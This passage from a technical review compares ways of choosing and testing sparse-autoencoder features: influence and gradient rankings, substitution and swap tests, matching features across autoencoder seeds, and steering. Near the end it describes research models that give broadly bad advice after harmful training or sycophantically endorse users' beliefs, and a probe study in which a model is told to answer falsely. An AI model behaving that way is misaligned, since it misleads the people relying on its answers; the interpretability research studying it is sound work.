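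They ranked features in four ways: by an influence score, by activation strength, by how often the feature fires, and at random. For seven values of k from 25 to 200, they kept the top k features and zeroed the rest. They also ran the opposite test, zeroing the top k and keeping the rest.

The influence score is based on influence functions, a standard method for tracing a prediction back to training data. An influence function estimates how the loss on a test question would change if training had given slightly more weight to a particular example. Yu and colleagues divide this estimate among the features active on that example, using each feature's activation times a gradient, and average the results over the training examples most relevant to the question.

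The influence ranking did best in both tests, for both models and on both sets of questions. Removing its top 50 to 100 features sharply lowered the logit of the correct answer and changed many of the models' answers. Removing random features caused only gradual damage, and removing the top features by strength or frequency had an effect in between. Keeping only the top k features by influence preserved more of the models' original answers than the other rankings did, at every k. The agreement between the tests is informative because the best features to keep can differ from the best ones to remove, as in the toy model.

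The comparison isn't quite fair, though. The influence score uses the loss on the test question's correct answer, and the tests measure how the model's support for that answer changes. Rankings by activation strength or frequency don't use that answer. Attribution patching would have been a stronger baseline, since it also uses a gradient from the output but needs no training data. Without that baseline, the results show that a ranking based on the output beats two rankings based only on activations, but not that tracing influence through the training data adds anything.

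### Swapping values between two prompts

The third design patches a whole set of features from one prompt into a run on another prompt that produces a different output. The baseline is the unedited run, and a full score means the output changed as much as it would if the whole activation were patched. A high score shows the set carries the difference between the prompts, but the test can't detect a precondition that is the same in both prompts, such as d in the toy model.

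The swap can also be reversed, so that the chosen set keeps its values and everything else takes its value from the other prompt. Nainani, Reimer and colleagues used this version on ESM-2, a protein language model, in *Mechanistic evidence that motif-gated domain recognition drives contact prediction* (2025). ESM-2 reads a protein as a string of amino acids, and its activations can be used to predict which amino acids touch when the protein folds.

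In the cases chosen for this test, a tiny change in the input causes a large change in the prediction. With most of the protein MetXA hidden, the model hardly detects the contacts between two distant segments. Revealing two more amino acids raises the model's score from 0.02 to 0.58, where 1 is the score with the whole sequence visible. For another protein, TOP2, revealing four more amino acids raises the score from 0.06 to 0.86.

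The dictionary has 4,096 features at each of eight layers. Each feature can have a different value at each of about 400 positions, so Nainani and colleagues ranked about 13 million pairs of a feature and a position by their estimated indirect effects. They gave every pair outside the top K its value from the low-scoring input and let the model recompute the top K as it ran. They then looked for the K at which the score reached 70% of its high value.

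It took 2,401 pairs for MetXA and 1,801 for TOP2, which are 0.022% and 0.015% of the total. Most pairs are inactive, though. Each autoencoder allows 64 active features per position, or 1 in 64, so the sets are about 1.4% and 1.0% of the active pairs, which is still a small share. Smaller sets may also be sufficient, since the ranking scored each pair separately and could include redundant ones. The paper doesn't test another ranking, so it can't show how much the choice of ranking matters.

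The reconstruction errors also contribute to these scores. To measure how much, Nainani and colleagues gave every feature in one layer its value from the low-scoring input and kept only the error from the high-scoring input. The table shows their results, converted to the share of the gap between the two scores that the error alone restores.

| Layer | MetXA | TOP2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1% | 34% |
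| 8 | 42% | 66% |
| 12 | 24% | 4.5% |

At layer 8 of TOP2, the error alone almost reaches the 70% target, so almost any set of features would appear sufficient. Nainani and colleagues exclude this layer from their TOP2 analysis, and elsewhere they count only the improvement over the error-only score. Researchers who keep the error in a substitution test should also report the score with no features.

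The sets within single layers were small enough to inspect. Layer 4 needed 30 pairs for MetXA, and ten of them fired on short sequence patterns. One feature fires two places before the amino acid isoleucine, and at one position it switches on only when the input reveals that isoleucine. Ablating all ten pairs removed 35% of the improvement over the error-only score. About two-thirds of the layer 4 pairs had no clear interpretation. In layers 8 and 12, some features responded to families of protein structure, including families to which MetXA doesn't belong. Both proteins were chosen because they show a sudden jump, so the same mechanism may not apply to other proteins.

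Makelov and colleagues instead tried to change the output by swapping as few features as possible. Suppose they want to change the answer in a prompt from John to Mary. Let h_s be the activation on the original prompt and h_t the activation on a prompt that differs only in having Mary as the answer. They look for a set R of features to remove from h_s and a set A of features to add from h_t, with at most k features in total, that minimises

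‖h_s − Σ_R z_i(s) d_i + Σ_A z_i(t) d_i − h_t‖

where z_i(s) and z_i(t) are a feature's values on the two prompts. Checking every combination would take too long, so they use a greedy search that picks features one at a time. They run a new search for each prompt and don't require the features to have a human interpretation. An edit succeeds if the model then predicts the same next word as it does when h_t replaces h_s completely.

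An edit could pass this test by replacing nearly everything in h_s, which would say little about whether the dictionary separates the answer from the other attributes. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measure how much of the reconstruction the edit removes. Each feature gets the weight

w_i = z_i d_i · (ĥ − b) / ‖ĥ − b‖²

and the weights of all the active features add up to 1. Removing features with a total weight near 1 means throwing away nearly the whole reconstruction.

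With the supervised dictionary, an edit removes one direction and adds another. Edits to the answer and to the order of the names led the model to the same prediction as the full replacement more than 80% of the time. Edits to the repeated name were harder to judge, because the model often made that same prediction without any edit.

The autoencoders in the 2024 study did less well than the supervised dictionary. Those trained on the task's prompts could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the answer, but they needed more features to do it. Those trained on web text often needed 32 or more features to have a detectable effect, and the edits sometimes removed nearly the whole reconstruction. As a control, Makelov and colleagues trained autoencoders on the task's prompts with decoder directions fixed at their random starting values. These did much worse than the ordinary task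 autoencoders but about as well as the ones trained on web text. This is a poor result for the kind of general-purpose dictionary that researchers usually screen for features.

### Choosing the set by its description

Makelov and colleagues also let a fingerprint choose the features for a substitution test. They score how well a description such as "the answer is Mary" fits a feature by comparing the prompts on which the feature fires with the prompts the description covers. Precision is the share of the feature's prompts that fit the description, recall is the share of the description's prompts on which the feature fires, and

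F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

If a feature fires on 50 prompts, and Mary is the answer to 40 of those and to 60 prompts overall, its precision is 0.80, its recall is 0.67 and its F1 is 0.73. The score depends only on when the feature fires, so it is an activation fingerprint.

In one experiment, researchers either kept only the features with an F1 of at least 0.6 for some description or removed those features. For the task autoencoders, keeping only these features often preserved much of the model's performance, and removing them often destroyed much of it. The descriptions included combinations of attributes and groups of names, so a feature had many chances to reach that threshold.

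They also repeated the editing test with features chosen by F1, a score based only on firing. To change the answer from John to Mary, they removed the active features with the highest F1 for John and added those with the highest F1 for Mary. They compared sets of two, four and six features chosen this way with sets of the same size from the unrestricted search, which used the target activation. For the task autoencoders, the sets chosen by F1 were not much worse at changing the output on this task.

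However, the unrestricted search isn't an upper limit, because it minimises the distance to the target activation. Makelov and colleagues note that one could search for the best effect on the output instead. A small difference between F1 and the unrestricted search could mean that F1 is good, or that the search is poor because it has the wrong objective.

Screening by F1 can also miss features that matter as a group. Makelov and colleagues found that autoencoders often split the order of the names, which has only two values, across ten or more features. Each fired on a small, mostly separate group of prompts with no clear meaning. Suppose ten features each fire on a different tenth of the prompts where the answer comes first. Each has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, so its F1 is 0.18. A cutoff of 0.6 would discard all ten, even though together they identify the order perfectly. The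 unrestricted search doesn't have this problem, because it can choose a different feature for each prompt.

Sometimes a concept matters to the model but the dictionary has no suitable features for it, so it is missing from the list that a screen ranks. At one attention head, ablating either the answer or the repeated name changed the logit difference by about 0.5, yet the autoencoders consistently learned features for individual answers and few for individual repeated names. Makelov and colleagues suspected that this was because the answer's directions were slightly longer. When they shrank those directions in the activations, the autoencoders learned more features for the repeated name.

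The 2025 version of the study reports better results for autoencoders. It adds two newer types, gated and TopK, and selects the autoencoders for editing more carefully. With edits of just two features, the original type was still much worse than the supervised dictionary, but the newer types, especially TopK, were competitive with it. The newer types did best when the search was unrestricted. Part of the failure in 2024 therefore came from the autoencoders, and a low score in a substitution test can reflect a poor dictionary as well as a poor choice of features.

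The good results are for autoencoders trained on the task's own prompts, and the TopK ones had only three active features per activation, to match the supervised dictionary. When an edit removed one feature and added another, each was chosen by F1 from three candidates, so there were nine possible edits and a random choice would find the best one a ninth of the time. Choosing from the thousands of candidates in a general-purpose dictionary is a much harder test of a fingerprint.

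## Replacing a feature with its match from another autoencoder

The experiments so far have mostly ranked features within a single autoencoder. Training a second autoencoder on the same layer with a different random seed changes its starting weights and often the order of its training data, and it learns a partly different set of features. If ablating one feature stops a model from choosing "are", the result may therefore reflect something about the model, or only about one training run of the autoencoder. A researcher can test this by looking for the matching feature in a second autoencoder, ablating that instead, and checking whether the output changes in the same way.

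### Finding the match

One method compares features by their decoder cosine, the cosine between their decoder directions. A one-to-one assignment then gives each feature a different partner from the second autoencoder, choosing the pairs that maximize the sum of the cosines. Suppose features A1 and A2 have cosines of 0.9 and 0.85 with B1, and 0.8 and 0.1 with B2. Pairing A1 with its closest match, B1, would leave A2 with B2, for a total of 1.0. The assignment instead pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.65. Every feature gets a partner, even if nothing in the second autoencoder resembles it.

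The other method compares activation fingerprints. The researcher runs both autoencoders on the same text and pairs each feature in one with the feature in the other whose activations correlate best with its own.

Decoder cosine doesn't measure when features fire. Two features might both push the output towards "are", one firing on plural nouns and the other on plural determiners. Their cosine could be 1, but ablating them would change the output at different words. Activation correlation doesn't measure the direction each feature adds, so two features that fire on exactly the same words could have a correlation of 1 but different effects.

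### The output test

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* reports a direct test by Karl Li on two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP. A vision encoder cuts an image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Its layers then refine these lists much as a language model's layers refine its tokens. In each of three settings, Li trained five autoencoders from different seeds, sampled 128 features from each, and matched each sampled feature to one in each of the other four autoencoders by decoder cosine. This gave 2,560 pairs per setting.

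The output test ablates a feature and records δ, the change in the encoder's final output on 500 images. It then restores the feature, ablates the match and records the new change, δ′. The output error is

ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

with both sums running over all the images. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25, so the two changes may differ by up to half the size of the first. If they are equally large, passing requires a cosine of at least 0.875 between them. A match that pushes in exactly the right direction at half the strength just passes.

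At layer 6 of DINOv2, 12% of pairs passed, compared with 41% at layer 11 of SigLIP and 70% at layer 11 of DINOv2 with a dictionary half as large (3,072 features instead of 6,144). A stricter limit of 0.1 lowers these shares to 8%, 34% and 61%, and a looser limit of 0.5 raises them to 16%, 46% and 75%. How often a feature has a working replacement therefore depends much more on the layer and the dictionary than on the limit.

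Almost no control pairs passed. Li matched features into autoencoders whose decoder directions stayed random, and none of the 3,200 pairs in each setting passed. None passed when Li shuffled the matches among the sampled features, either. One pair in 5,120 passed when the autoencoders were trained on random numbers with the same covariance as the real activations. These controls show that the test doesn't pass just any pair, but the first two were weak because a random direction or a random partner is unlikely to resemble the original.

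A more informative check used copies of the trained autoencoders with the decoder directions unchanged but the encoder weights shuffled among the features. Each feature's match therefore had a decoder cosine of exactly 1 but fired in the wrong places. None of these 640 pairs passed in any setting.

Passing the substitution test shows that two features have nearly the same effect, but that effect may not be important. Two features that barely change the output can pass if they change it in the same way.

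### Screening pairs before the output test

Most of the compute in the output test goes to running the later layers for every ablation. Li tried two rules that predict the result without running those layers, so they can serve as a screen for the substitution.

The cosine rule predicts a pass if the decoder cosine is at least 0.96 and the cosine between the two features' encoder weights is at least 0.71. Li fitted these thresholds on a separate group of autoencoders. The layer rule instead compares what the two features add to the activations at the edited layer. Replacing the changes in output with these contributions turns the formula for ε into

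layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the decoder cosine, ρ is the cosine between the two features' values across all tokens, and r is the overall size of the match's values divided by the overall size of the first feature's values. The rule predicts a pass if the layer error is at most 0.25. Two features with the same direction and strength (c = r = 1) but only partly overlapping activations (ρ = 0.6) have a layer error of 0.8, so the rule predicts a failure.

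The table counts wrong predictions out of 2,560. The last column counts the pairs for which the output test itself gave different verdicts on the two halves of the images.

| Setting | Pairs that pass | Cosine rule wrong | Layer rule wrong | Halves disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 | 57 | 34 | 28 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 | 66 | 23 | 41 |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half-size dictionary | 1,790 | 86 | 34 | 46 |

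The cosine rule agrees with the output test on about 97% to 98% of pairs, and the layer rule agrees on about 99%. Li devised the layer rule after seeing the results, but its advantage held on 500 new images and on a second sample of features.

Agreement is high partly because many of the failures are easy to predict. At layer 6 of DINOv2, predicting that every pair fails would be right 88% of the time. The cosine rule missed 53 of the 304 passing pairs there, but only four of the 255 pairs it accepted failed. This balance suits someone who wants to reuse an edit, because wrongly rejecting a pair only leaves a usable match unused.

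At that layer, the layer rule takes about a hundredth of a second per pair beyond the shared work of computing the activations, and the output test takes about one second. Running the output test only on the pairs where the two rules disagree would limit it to 37 to 68 pairs per setting, but would still leave 13 to 27 wrong predictions among the pairs where they agree.

Later layers cause some of the errors. One pair in the half-size dictionary had a layer error of 0.178 but an output error of 0.451, and the gap persisted on 250 new images. Only one layer follows the edited layer in that setting, so that single layer amplified a fairly small difference.

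### Equal totals, different features

Yeung (2026), in *How Small Can We Go?*, made a similar comparison on GPT-2 small. Training an autoencoder can require storing a huge number of activations, and Yeung wanted to know how far they could be compressed without changing the features the autoencoder learns. Yeung trained an autoencoder, retrained it after changing the stored activations or the seed, and counted a feature as retained if some feature in the new autoencoder correlated with it above 0.9.

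Retraining on identical data with the same seed reproduced every feature. Retraining with a new seed retained 23.0% of the features that fired on more than one token in a thousand. Lowering the threshold for a match to 0.7 raised this to 59.4%, which means that many of the features not counted as retained had a weaker match.

For 300 features, Yeung also tested whether the match had the same effect as the original. Yeung ablated the original feature at the 32 places in held-out text where it fired most strongly, recorded how the log-probabilities of the next token changed, and then did the same for the match at those places. A pair counted as having the same effect if the cosine between the two sets of changes was above 0.9.

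| What changed before retraining | Matched by correlation | Same effect | Matched pairs with the same effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stored value in a million, by the smallest possible step | 73.0% | 79.7% | 94.5% |
| Storage at 4 bits per value, after standardising each coordinate | 38.7% | 38.7% | 73.3% |
| Seed (first new seed) | 26.0% | 22.7% | 53.8% |
| Seed (second new seed) | 22.3% | 23.3% | 64.2% |

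With 4-bit storage and the same seed, 116 of 300 features (38.7%) matched by correlation, and 116 also had the same causal effect. With a new seed, an average of 23.0% had the same effect. The equal totals for the same seed overstate how well correlation predicts function, because they include different features. Of the 116 features that matched by correlation, 85 (73.3%) had the same effect and 31 did not. Another 31 had the same effect without matching. Across conditions, the two criteria agreed on 79% to 86% of individual features.

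Yeung's criterion for having the same effect is also more lenient than the output test in two ways. It uses cosine similarity, which ignores size, so a match with ten times the effect would count. It tests only the places where the original feature fires most strongly, so it misses any changes the match causes elsewhere.

### Replacing one feature with several

When a feature has no good match, the second autoencoder may still represent it, split into several features, as Makelov and colleagues found with the order of names.

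Li tested this with two kinds of replacement. A greedy search picked up to eight features from the second autoencoder, one at a time, choosing each to bring their combined contribution closer to the original feature's. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, fitted a weighted sum of all the features in the second autoencoder. In every setting, at most five more pairs passed with greedy search than with the single match, and 41 to 62 more passed with regression.

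Most of the gain came from pairs that already matched fairly well. Among pairs with a decoder or encoder cosine of 0.7 or below, only 2 of 2,048, 4 of 1,222 and 11 of 544 passed in the three settings, even with regression. Similarly, Yeung found that combining the four best-correlated features in GPT-2 small recovered only about 13.5% of the features lost when the seed changed.

Simple splitting therefore explains few of the missing matches, but the second autoencoder could still represent the same information in another way. For example, it might have a feature for all plural nouns where the first has one for plural animals. Multiplying the broad feature by a fixed weight can't reproduce the narrow one, because the broad feature also fires on "tables".

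The lost features may be easier to replace as a large group than individually. Yeung summarised the features' decoder directions with 64 directions and measured how well these captured the unmatched features of a new autoencoder. When the new autoencoder was trained with a different seed, the 64 directions captured its features 92% as well as they captured those of the original, compared with at most 33% for random directions. Testing whether one group can replace another would still require ablating whole groups, since overlapping directions don't guarantee similar effects.

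### Similar scores from different features

Two autoencoders can do equally well on benchmarks without sharing many features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared them with ones trained on 500 million. They matched features once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities exceeded 0.7.

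For one type of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, a version trained on 5 million tokens scored only 0.007 lower on recovery of next-token prediction than the version trained on the full data. Its best single feature for identifying a given concept was also about as accurate. But the two autoencoders shared only 2.2% of their features. With 50 million tokens, the gap in recovery shrank to 0.002 and the shared portion rose to 28.9%.

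Because the recovery scores are so close to 1, the gap between them understates the relative difference in how much is lost. On Qwen3-8B, one autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens scored 0.984, and its full-data counterpart scored 0.989. The smaller run therefore lost about 1.6% instead of 1.1%, which is nearly 50% more.

Two dictionaries can score similarly on a benchmark without sharing features, because the benchmark selects the best features for each task separately in each dictionary. Both may contain a good feature for a concept, even if those two features fire on different examples of it. Agreement on a feature's closest partner is also weak evidence that the dictionaries share that feature. At 5 million tokens, both assignments matched 66.6% of features to the same partner, but the closest available partner can still be a poor match. In one pair from another type of autoencoder,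 the small-data feature fired on words about cancer and medical research, while its partner fired on mathematical expressions and lists.

It is harder to say how much of the mismatch comes from having less data. The study has no comparison between two full-data autoencoders with different seeds. Yeung, using a similar criterion on GPT-2 small, found that a new seed alone left only 30.6% of features shared. A figure of 28.9% may therefore be close to what an ordinary change of seed would produce. (In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the features have the same index in both dictionaries. That would be an unlikely coincidence unless the runs had the same starting weights, in which case a new seed might reduce the overlap further.)

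Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, with enough data, the features will agree if training finds the best solution and that solution is unique apart from the order of the features. The proof doesn't establish that real activations meet the second condition. If they don't, more data could keep improving the scores without making the dictionaries agree.

### How close a match has to be

Matching worked much better for Li than for Yeung. At least 98% of the pairs that Li's cosine rule accepted passed the output test, while only about 59% of the pairs that Yeung matched across seeds had the same effect. The two studies used different models and tests, but their matching rules also differed in strictness. Yeung's rule, a correlation above 0.9, doesn't limit how far apart the two features' directions can be.

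Even requiring both c and ρ to be at least 0.9 would not be enough. With c = ρ = 0.9 and equal strengths, the layer error is 2 − 2 × 0.81 = 0.38, above the 0.25 limit. To pass at equal strengths, the product of c and ρ must be at least 0.875, or about 0.935 each if they are equal.

Matches that pass the same threshold can also differ in quality. In Yeung's experiment, about 74% of the features matched at 0.9 after the smallest change to the data also exceeded 0.95, compared with 47% after a change of seed. That may help explain why effects agreed much more often after the data change.

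Looser matching can still be adequate for comparing training methods. The conditions rank in the same order by Yeung's causal and correlational counts, except for the two new seeds, which nearly tied. To make a claim about one feature, a researcher needs a strict match on direction, firing and strength, and then needs to run the ablation if a mistake would be serious.

The type of edit also determines what has to match. Steering doesn't depend on when the feature fires, so only the decoder direction has to match. Li's shuffled copies failed every ablation test but would steer the encoder exactly as the originals do.

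## Studies that choose features one way and test them another

The most direct way to test how far to trust a fingerprint would be to rank the same features by fingerprint and by functional recovery, then compare the rankings. A brief search found no study that does this. In the two closest studies, Yu and colleagues compare four rankings, and Makelov and colleagues swap features chosen by when they fire. Neither study measures how well a feature's fingerprint predicts the share of the behaviour it restores.

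Several other studies choose features by one score and then ablate them or steer with them, which gives only indirect evidence about which features causally matter. Ablation can miss a redundant feature, such as the plural noun feature in the toy model, and steering can produce a behaviour through a feature that the model doesn't normally use for it. These studies can still show whether the features with high scores are the ones that change the output when edited.

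### Predicting an edit from activations

Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Guo and colleagues ranked features for questions of this kind by FDFI, a score for how well a feature's activations predict the model's output, adjusted for dependence between features. Ablating the top feature of the 39 that FDFI selected raised the probability to 0.353. Ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403, although that edit was only a quarter as large. The 23rd feature had therefore been lowering the probability of the answer. Gradient estimates of the two changes, in standard deviations of the answer's log-probability, were 0.012 and 0.224, close to the true values of 0.015 and 0.201.

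Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, using a rule that required a task where the gradient had outperformed FDFI. On two other prompts from the same task, ablating the 23rd feature raised the probability of the answer by only 1.4 and 0.7 percentage points. The example illustrates how the rankings can differ, but it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

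Their main experiments cover GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B on eleven tasks, such as naming capitals and adding numbers. For each feature, they fitted a straight line that predicts the answer's log-probability from how far the last token's activation extends along the feature's direction. The slope is the effect one might expect from observation alone. They compared this slope with the gradient along the same direction and with the actual effect of an edit.

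For the features that FDFI selected, the gradient was typically 2.8% to 4.6% as large as the slope. For features chosen for their steep slopes, the real effect of a small steering step was typically 0.25% to 0.76% of what the slope implied. The gradient predicted the effects of these small steps almost exactly, as expected, because a gradient is by definition the effect of a very small step. Ablation is a better test because the researcher doesn't choose the size of the edit. The table gives two measures of how well each prediction matched the real effects of ablating single features.

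| Model | Right sign, gradient | Right sign, slope | Correlation, gradient | Correlation, slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.97 | 0.42 |

The slopes get the sign right less than half the time, mostly because Guo and colleagues count a prediction of no change as the wrong sign. The slope uses only the last token, so it predicts no change for a feature that fires only earlier in the prompt. They also fitted slopes to activations averaged over the whole prompt, which almost always gave a nonzero prediction. The sign of that prediction still disagreed with the gradient's for 34% to 54% of features on the first three models, and for about 16% on Llama. On three of the four models, then, even the fairer slopes predicted poorly whether ablating a feature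 would raise or lower the answer's probability.

The gradient's advantage in choosing features shrank as the edits got larger. In 28 combinations of model and task, Guo and colleagues checked whether each score ranked the feature with the largest steering effect first. The gradient did in all 28 when they steered by one standard deviation of the feature's score, in 16 when they steered by the feature's maximum activation, and in 5 when they steered by five times that maximum. FDFI did in 4, 3 and 2 combinations respectively, close to the 3.3 expected from a random choice.

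They also chose up to ten features per task by several rules and ablated each set on held-out prompts. Ablating the sets chosen by gradient changed the answer's log-probability by an average of 0.72 standard deviations more than ablating the sets chosen by activation contrast, which compared prompts in the top and bottom thirds by the answer's log-probability. Most of the gap came from Gemma-2-9B, where it was 1.80, and there was no gap on Gemma-2-2B. The gradient's average lead over FDFI was 0.49, but the 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 1.44, so FDFI may have done just as well.

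The gradient rule also has an advantage in this test that is unrelated to finding important features. It selects the set whose predicted effects have the largest sum, so it favours features with effects in the same direction. The contrast rule ranks features by the absolute size of the difference and ignores the direction of their effects. If it picked one feature with an effect of +0.5 and another with −0.5, ablating both would change nothing on average, even though each feature matters.

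### The features nearest to a probe

Another way to choose features from activations is to train a probe for a concept and take the features whose decoder directions are closest to the probe's direction. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested this on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They asked the model to judge factual statements "True" or "False" and told it to answer incorrectly. Their probe is a direction w at layer 20 that separates true statements from false ones almost perfectly under this instruction (ROC-AUC 0.98).

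They ranked the dictionary's 16,384 features by closeness to the probe, |w · d_i|, and separately by the average size of the gradient of m with respect to the feature's value, where m is the logit of "True" minus that of "False". The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, though chance alone would give less than one.

Removing the whole probe direction from the activation flipped the model's answer on 18.1% of statements. Ablating 16 features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 12.1%. Ablating the 16 features closest to the probe flipped 6.8%, and ablating 16 random features flipped 0.7%. Ablating the features from both lists flipped more answers than ablating the 16 closest to the probe, even though it removed less of the activation's length (5.7% compared with 13.9%).

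Tiwari and colleagues describe the shared features as recovering two-thirds of the direction's effect. That figure is the ratio of 12.1 to 18.1, which compares the damage from two removals, so it doesn't measure functional recovery. In a run on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and 4 changed the other way. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the flips didn't make the model more honest.

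A separate set of runs included two more ways of choosing 16 features. The last column gives the relative change in the probe's own score for the statement.

| Features chosen by | Answers flipped | Change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| A learned mask | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| Both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Closeness to the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Gradient alone | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Chance | 0.8% | 0.002 |

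Ranking features by the gradient alone did no better than ranking them by closeness to the probe. Neither ranking uses how strongly a feature fires, so either can put features near the top whose ablation does nothing. The comparison doesn't include attribution patching, which does take firing strength into account.

The mask does use the feature values. It learns a weight between 0 and 1 for each feature, so that the weighted sum of z_i(w · d_i) reproduces the probe's score with few features. It doesn't use the model's answers, yet its top 16 features flipped almost as many answers as removing the whole direction did. A score based on activations can therefore work well if it starts from a direction that already affects the output, as this one does.

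The shared features did twice as well as the top features on either list, which is harder to explain. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that these features are active as well as aligned with the probe. But neither ranking measures activity, so a feature can appear on both lists without being active.

The result also depends on the number of features ablated. Ablating the top 96 shared features flipped 31% of answers, but ablating all 126 flipped only 10%, because the lowest-ranked ones had the opposite effect. When Tiwari and colleagues chose features on half the statements and ablated them on the other half, the shared set's lead shrank. Ablating the shared set flipped 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for features that ranked highly only by closeness to the probe. These figures all come from one layer of one model.

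### Detecting a word and producing it

A feature can detect a concept well and still be useless for making the model talk about it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measure the two roles separately. They first pass a feature's decoder direction straight to the model's output layer to find the 20 words or word pieces it promotes most.

The input score measures whether the feature fires on the same words. Arad and colleagues take texts on which the feature fires strongly and find the word in each text that activates the feature most. The score is the share of these words that are among the 20 words.

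The output score measures whether steering with the feature makes the model more likely to produce the words. They run the model on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", with and without strong steering. If the highest-ranked of the 20 words has rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of V words, then

P = (1 − r/V) · p

output score = P(with steering) − P(without steering)

V is about 256,000 here, so P is almost equal to p when the word ranks near the top.

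One feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B fires on the word "primary" and promotes it. Its input score is 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. Under strong steering, the model repeats "school", as though the last word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 promotes "hair" and has an output score of 0.81, but its input score is zero. Moderate steering with this feature produces a coherent sentence about a girl and her hair.

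Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, 6,800 in all. Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. High input scores were common in the first half of the layers, and high output scores were common in the last third. Features in the middle layers usually scored low on both.

The input score is a narrow activation fingerprint. A feature that fires reliably on questions and promotes "because" would score zero, since it doesn't fire on the word it promotes. So the fact that few features score high on both measures doesn't show that features with a clear activation pattern are generally poor for steering.

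To test the output score, they steered with each feature and counted how many of its 20 words appeared in each short text the model produced. The average count was about 0.5 to 0.6 for all features, and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Discarding the same number of features at random made no significant difference. Part of the gain comes from choosing later layers, because features there already averaged about 0.8 without filtering. The test also resembles the score, since both are higher when steering makes the model produce the same 20 words.

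AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, gives a more independent test. Each concept comes with an SAE feature, and the score combines ratings of how well the steered text expresses the concept, how fluent it is and how well it follows the user's instruction. The table gives results for the chat version of Gemma-2-9B. ReFT-r1 learns a steering direction from examples of each concept.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
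|---|---|---|
| SAE features, published result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a twofold to threefold improvement, but this compares their filtered features with the published result for unfiltered features. Compared with their own unfiltered rerun, filtering raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. The rest of the reported improvement came from the difference in scores between the two unfiltered runs, which may have arisen because they used different instructions or because the automatic grader is unstable.

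Filtering also seems to drop a concept when its feature scores too low, rather than find a better feature for it. If so, the filtered average covers only the concepts that are easier to steer, while the averages for ReFT-r1 and prompting cover every concept. A fairer comparison would score every method on the concepts that remain. The main results also don't include a filter based on the input score, so they show that the output score beats random filtering but not how much it beats an activation fingerprint.

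A feature can have a large effect on the output and still be impractical to steer with. *Look Before You Steer* found that in one late layer of a 9-billion-parameter model, 46% of the features that passed the contrast and effect screens didn't respond enough within the range of steering strengths, compared with 2.7% in an earlier layer.

### Looking for the cause of misaligned answers

OpenAI's interpretability researchers had been choosing the features whose activation changed most after a harmful round of training, then steering the model with them. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) keep the steering step but choose features by an estimate of each one's effect.

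They start with one model that sometimes behaves badly, and collect pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompts. For a given answer, let L be the loss, which is lower when the answer is more probable. Let g be its gradient with respect to the activation h at a prompt token, and h̄ the average activation over many prompts. The attribution of feature i at that token is

δ_i = −(g · d_i)((h − h̄) · d_i)

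This is attribution patching for mean ablation, except that it uses the activation's component along d_i in place of the feature's value. A positive result suggests that the feature made the answer more likely. The feature's score is the average result over the prompt's tokens for the bad answer minus the average for the good answer, so a feature that makes both answers more likely by the same amount scores zero.

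One test model gave bad advice on many subjects after training on inaccurate health information, and the other sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. The researchers used 35 pairs of answers for the first model and 148 for the second. Their dictionary had about two million features. They selected the 100 with the largest attribution difference and the 100 whose activation differed most between the misaligned model and a separate, aligned one. They then steered with each feature and had GPT-5 grade the answers.

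In both cases, the attribution list contained more features that could steer a model towards or away from the bad behaviour, and its features had a larger average effect. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of using a gradient, because the two scores also use different data. The attribution score compares good and bad answers from one model, while the activation score compares two models that may differ in many ways unrelated to the behaviour. The comparison would have been closer if the activation score had also compared good and bad answers from that same model.

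Dupre la Tour and Mossing also distinguish between features that could cause an answer and those that did. They expect the gradient alone to be better for finding features to steer with, because a feature can have a strong potential effect without being active on the prompt. Attribution includes the activation, so it is better for finding what produced the answer. However, they tested features by steering, and they didn't try the gradient alone. A feature that steers the model well may not have contributed to its original bad answers.

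The same feature had the highest attribution difference in both cases. Steering with it also increased each behaviour more than steering with any other feature on either list, raising the rate of misaligned answers by 53% and of undesirable endorsements by 40%. The texts that activate it most are long political arguments, but Dupre la Tour and Mossing named it "provocative" because steering with it made the model aggressive and inflammatory. Someone who read only the activating texts might have labelled it "politics" and overlooked it.

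### Improving the activation score

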